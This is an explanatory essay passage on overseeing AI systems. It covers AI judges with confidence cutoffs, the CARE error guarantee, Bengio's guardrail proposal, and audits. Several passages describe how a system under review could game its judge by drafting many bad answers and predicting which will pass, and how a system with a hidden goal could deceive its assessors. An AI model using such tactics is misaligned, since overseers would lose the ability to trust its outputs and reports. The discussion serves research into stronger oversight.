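Debates take too long to use on every output, so developers also use AI judges, which are usually cheaper and weaker than the systems they oversee. Shah and colleagues argue that such a judge must seek guidance on cases that are too hard for it, and therefore needs calibrated uncertainty about what the most reliable available oversight would conclude. The judge would inherit any errors in that oversight, just as a model trained on raters' verdicts inherits the raters' errors.

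*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested increasing human oversight when a system reports low confidence, and pointed out that better calibration is useful as soon as it helps choose cases for oversight better than chance. It also warned that calibrated safety reports might be harder to get from a system that can plan how to deceive its assessors.

Shah and colleagues have a similar worry about the system under review, which may behave differently because it knows a judge will assess it. Suppose a judge confidently approves 5% of bad answers. A single bad answer then has a 5% chance of approval, but a system that can draft 20 unrelated bad answers and predict which ones the judge will approve has a 64% chance of finding at least one that will pass. Overseers could not detect this risk from the judge's record on ordinary answers. Shah and colleagues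 recommend testing judges with real outputs that testers have altered slightly to contain known failures.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well the basic design works when nobody is trying to defeat it. JEV is a commercial model that chooses a verdict and gives a probability for each option, without writing any text. If its highest probability reached 90%, they kept its verdict. Otherwise, they sent the case to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per verdict. On 1,610 new pairs of responses, JEV alone picked the better response 90.9% of the time and GPT-6 alone 92.5%. The combination was right 93.4% of the time at 41% of GPT-6's cost, because the third of pairs sent to GPT-6 included 85% of JEV's errors.

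The cutoff can't catch errors that JEV makes confidently. When JEV saw each pair only once, it made 12% of its errors on one benchmark and 21% on another with confidence of 90% or more. For GPT-6, the shares were 25% and 41%. The AI fact-checker did worse than JEV, making more than half of its errors above the cutoff.

Style could mislead JEV, however. Among its verdicts at 90% confidence or more, 1.5% were wrong when the better response was more elaborately written, compared with 7.9% when the worse response was. A system that learns to write for a judge's approval could easily learn to write elaborately. On general chatbot responses with no reference text to check against, JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, while its confidence averaged 91%.

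Passing a case to a second judge helps only if that judge gets it right. On the harder benchmark, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors. Human overseers might make different mistakes, but, as with the fact-checkers, they improve the result only if they are more accurate than the AI system on the doubtful cases.

A cutoff may also fail on new work. With a different second judge, Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose a cutoff that should have lowered accuracy by no more than two points. On new pairs from the harder benchmark, it lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. They recommend labelling about 100 cases from the new task and choosing a cutoff that stays within the tolerance even on a pessimistic reading of those cases. This cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on two new tasks, the cautious cutoffs matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly,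 but JEV had to pass 74% of the cases to the second judge. If people had been the second judge, they would have had to decide all of those cases.

### A cutoff with a statistical guarantee

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that turns an error rate chosen by the user into a cutoff. If the user can tolerate errors in 5% of decisions, CARE sets the cutoff so that a final decision has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, even if the AI system's confidence is badly calibrated.

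The reasoning is similar to that behind prediction sets. In a simplified version, a developer takes 1,000 past cases with known answers. She scores each case as zero if the AI system was right and as the system's confidence if it was wrong. She sets the cutoff high enough that no more than 50 scores exceed it. If the next case comes from the same population, there is only about a 5% chance that it is another error above the cutoff. CARE's rule is stricter, and it weights the past cases to account for how CARE chose which ones people would label.

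CARE also uses people's answers to correct the AI system's later predictions and confidence, so that it needs their answers less often. In a test on videos of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, CARE sent 21.7% of cases for human review, compared with 57.1% for a method that set a cutoff on the AI system's original confidence.

Benchmark labels stood in for the reviewers' answers, so no people took part. The proof also assumes that human answers are always right. If reviewers got a quarter of their 21.7% of decisions wrong, their mistakes alone would affect 5.4% of all decisions, more than the tolerance allows. CARE would also learn from those mistakes.

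The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that cases arrive independently from a population that never changes. New kinds of work or a system that adapts to its judge would break that assumption. Even when the assumptions hold, the 5% limit applies to the average error over all decisions, including those that people make. If people decided 80% of cases and made no mistakes, a quarter of the answers accepted from the AI system could be wrong and the average error would still be 5%. Like calibration, a low average error can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup. In a driving test, CARE's average error stayed below the target in all six groups of scenarios that Zhang and colleagues examined, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

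### Guardrails that block risky actions

A guardrail checks an AI system's proposed action before it takes effect. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building one from a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. It could also refer unclear or high-risk cases to people.

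People would define harm and choose the limit once, but would not normally read these probabilities. The limit is an ordinary decision threshold. If blocking an action loses $1 of useful work and the harm would cost $10,000, the guardrail should block any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that harm.

A strict limit on the probability of harm from each action may still allow many harms over a million actions. If the probabilities are calibrated, they add up to the expected number of harms. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, a million allowed actions could bring up to an expected 100 harms. The total would be lower in practice, since most actions would be well below the limit. If the average risk per action were one in a million, the developer should expect one harm.

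Whether 100 harms would be acceptable depends on what they are. If each cost $10,000, the total would be $1 million, which may be a fair price for a million useful actions. But if the harm is a catastrophe that must never happen, 10,000 independent actions at the limit have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million actions requires a limit of about 1 in 100 million.

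The later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), limits how much releasing any one answer may raise the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it, and sets a separate limit on the total for the whole deployment. If the first limit let each answer double the odds, one answer could raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to only 2 in 10,000, but ten in a row could raise it to about 9%.

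Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that exceeds the deployment limit when used with its guardrail. The proof covers systems that understate harm in a coordinated way, as one with a hidden goal might, but not errors caused by too little data or computing power. A few such errors could push actual harm far above the estimate. Suppose a guardrail estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of a million actions, which implies ten harms. If 1,000 of those actions really have a 10% risk, they alone would cause about 100 harms.

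Probabilities this small are also hard to test. To be 95% confident that the average risk is below 1 in 10,000, a developer has to observe about 30,000 actions without any harm. For a risk below 1 in 100 million, the number rises to about 300 million. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the Scientist AI as still being built, so nobody yet knows how accurate its estimates would be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a different design for AI systems that take a series of actions. It offers statistical guarantees and continues calibration during use.

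Blocking must also be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Shah and colleagues point out that stopping the AI system from acting is not enough when a self-driving car is heading for a wall, because something else has to steer.

### The case for reading each number

People who set a cutoff or a limit can allow only for what they foresee. The clearest example is the definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to people. They say that a definition able to withstand a system searching it for gaps would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Until somebody has one, a guardrail may correctly calculate that an action is very unlikely to cause the harm its designers described, even when a person could see at once that it would cause a different harm.

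People may also know about a changed law or a client's unusual needs. They may care more about an error in one case than in another, although a single cutoff treats both alike. Expert reviewers could also correct many mistakes that a second AI judge would repeat, since the two best unaided researchers in Recchia's experiment were right far more often than GPT-4.

If a named person approves each action, it is at least clear who is accountable for it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some precisely worded policies. The proof doesn't show how often guardrails fail in practice, but the paper argues that people and institutions remain responsible when they do.

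### The case for rules and audits

These arguments show that people can contribute, but they need not read a probability to do so. A reviewer can record her own judgement, or a fact such as the changed law, before she sees the AI system's number, and a formula can combine the two. In the radiology data, this worked better than having the radiologists combine them. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI system to begin with, so a good rule should send people those cases.

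Setting rules can also make accountability more meaningful. An overseer who approves a thousand actions a day can be blamed for any of them but has no time to examine most of them, and fear of blame may change the threshold at which she approves an action. The people who choose a limit can write down how much harm each kind of error does, test the limit on past cases and defend it in public. They can also set stricter limits for actions that could do more damage.

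The most serious objection is that a rule can fail without anyone noticing. If answers marked 95% are right only 90% of the time after an update to the AI system, a program will go on accepting them. A person who reads every answer might sense that something has changed.

Random audits are a more reliable way to find out. Suppose a developer has experts check 400 randomly chosen answers marked 95%, and raises an alarm if at least 29 are wrong. If the label is still accurate, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the error rate has doubled to 10%, the audit will detect it about 97% of the time. CARE already sends some high-confidence cases to people, but it picks them for their value in training the system. They could serve as an audit only after a correction for how likely CARE was to choose each one.

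Auditors should reach their own verdict before they see the AI system's answer, or their verdict may shift towards it, as the freelancers' did. The ten unaided researchers in that experiment were about as accurate as those who saw GPT-4's answer, so hiding the answer need not make auditors less accurate. But the unaided researchers, like the fact-checkers, were wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often for an audit.

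Audits are much less useful for rare harms. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 as reliably as in the example would require auditing about 200,000 actions. Drift could go unnoticed on work that nobody can check, whether a program or a person reads the numbers.
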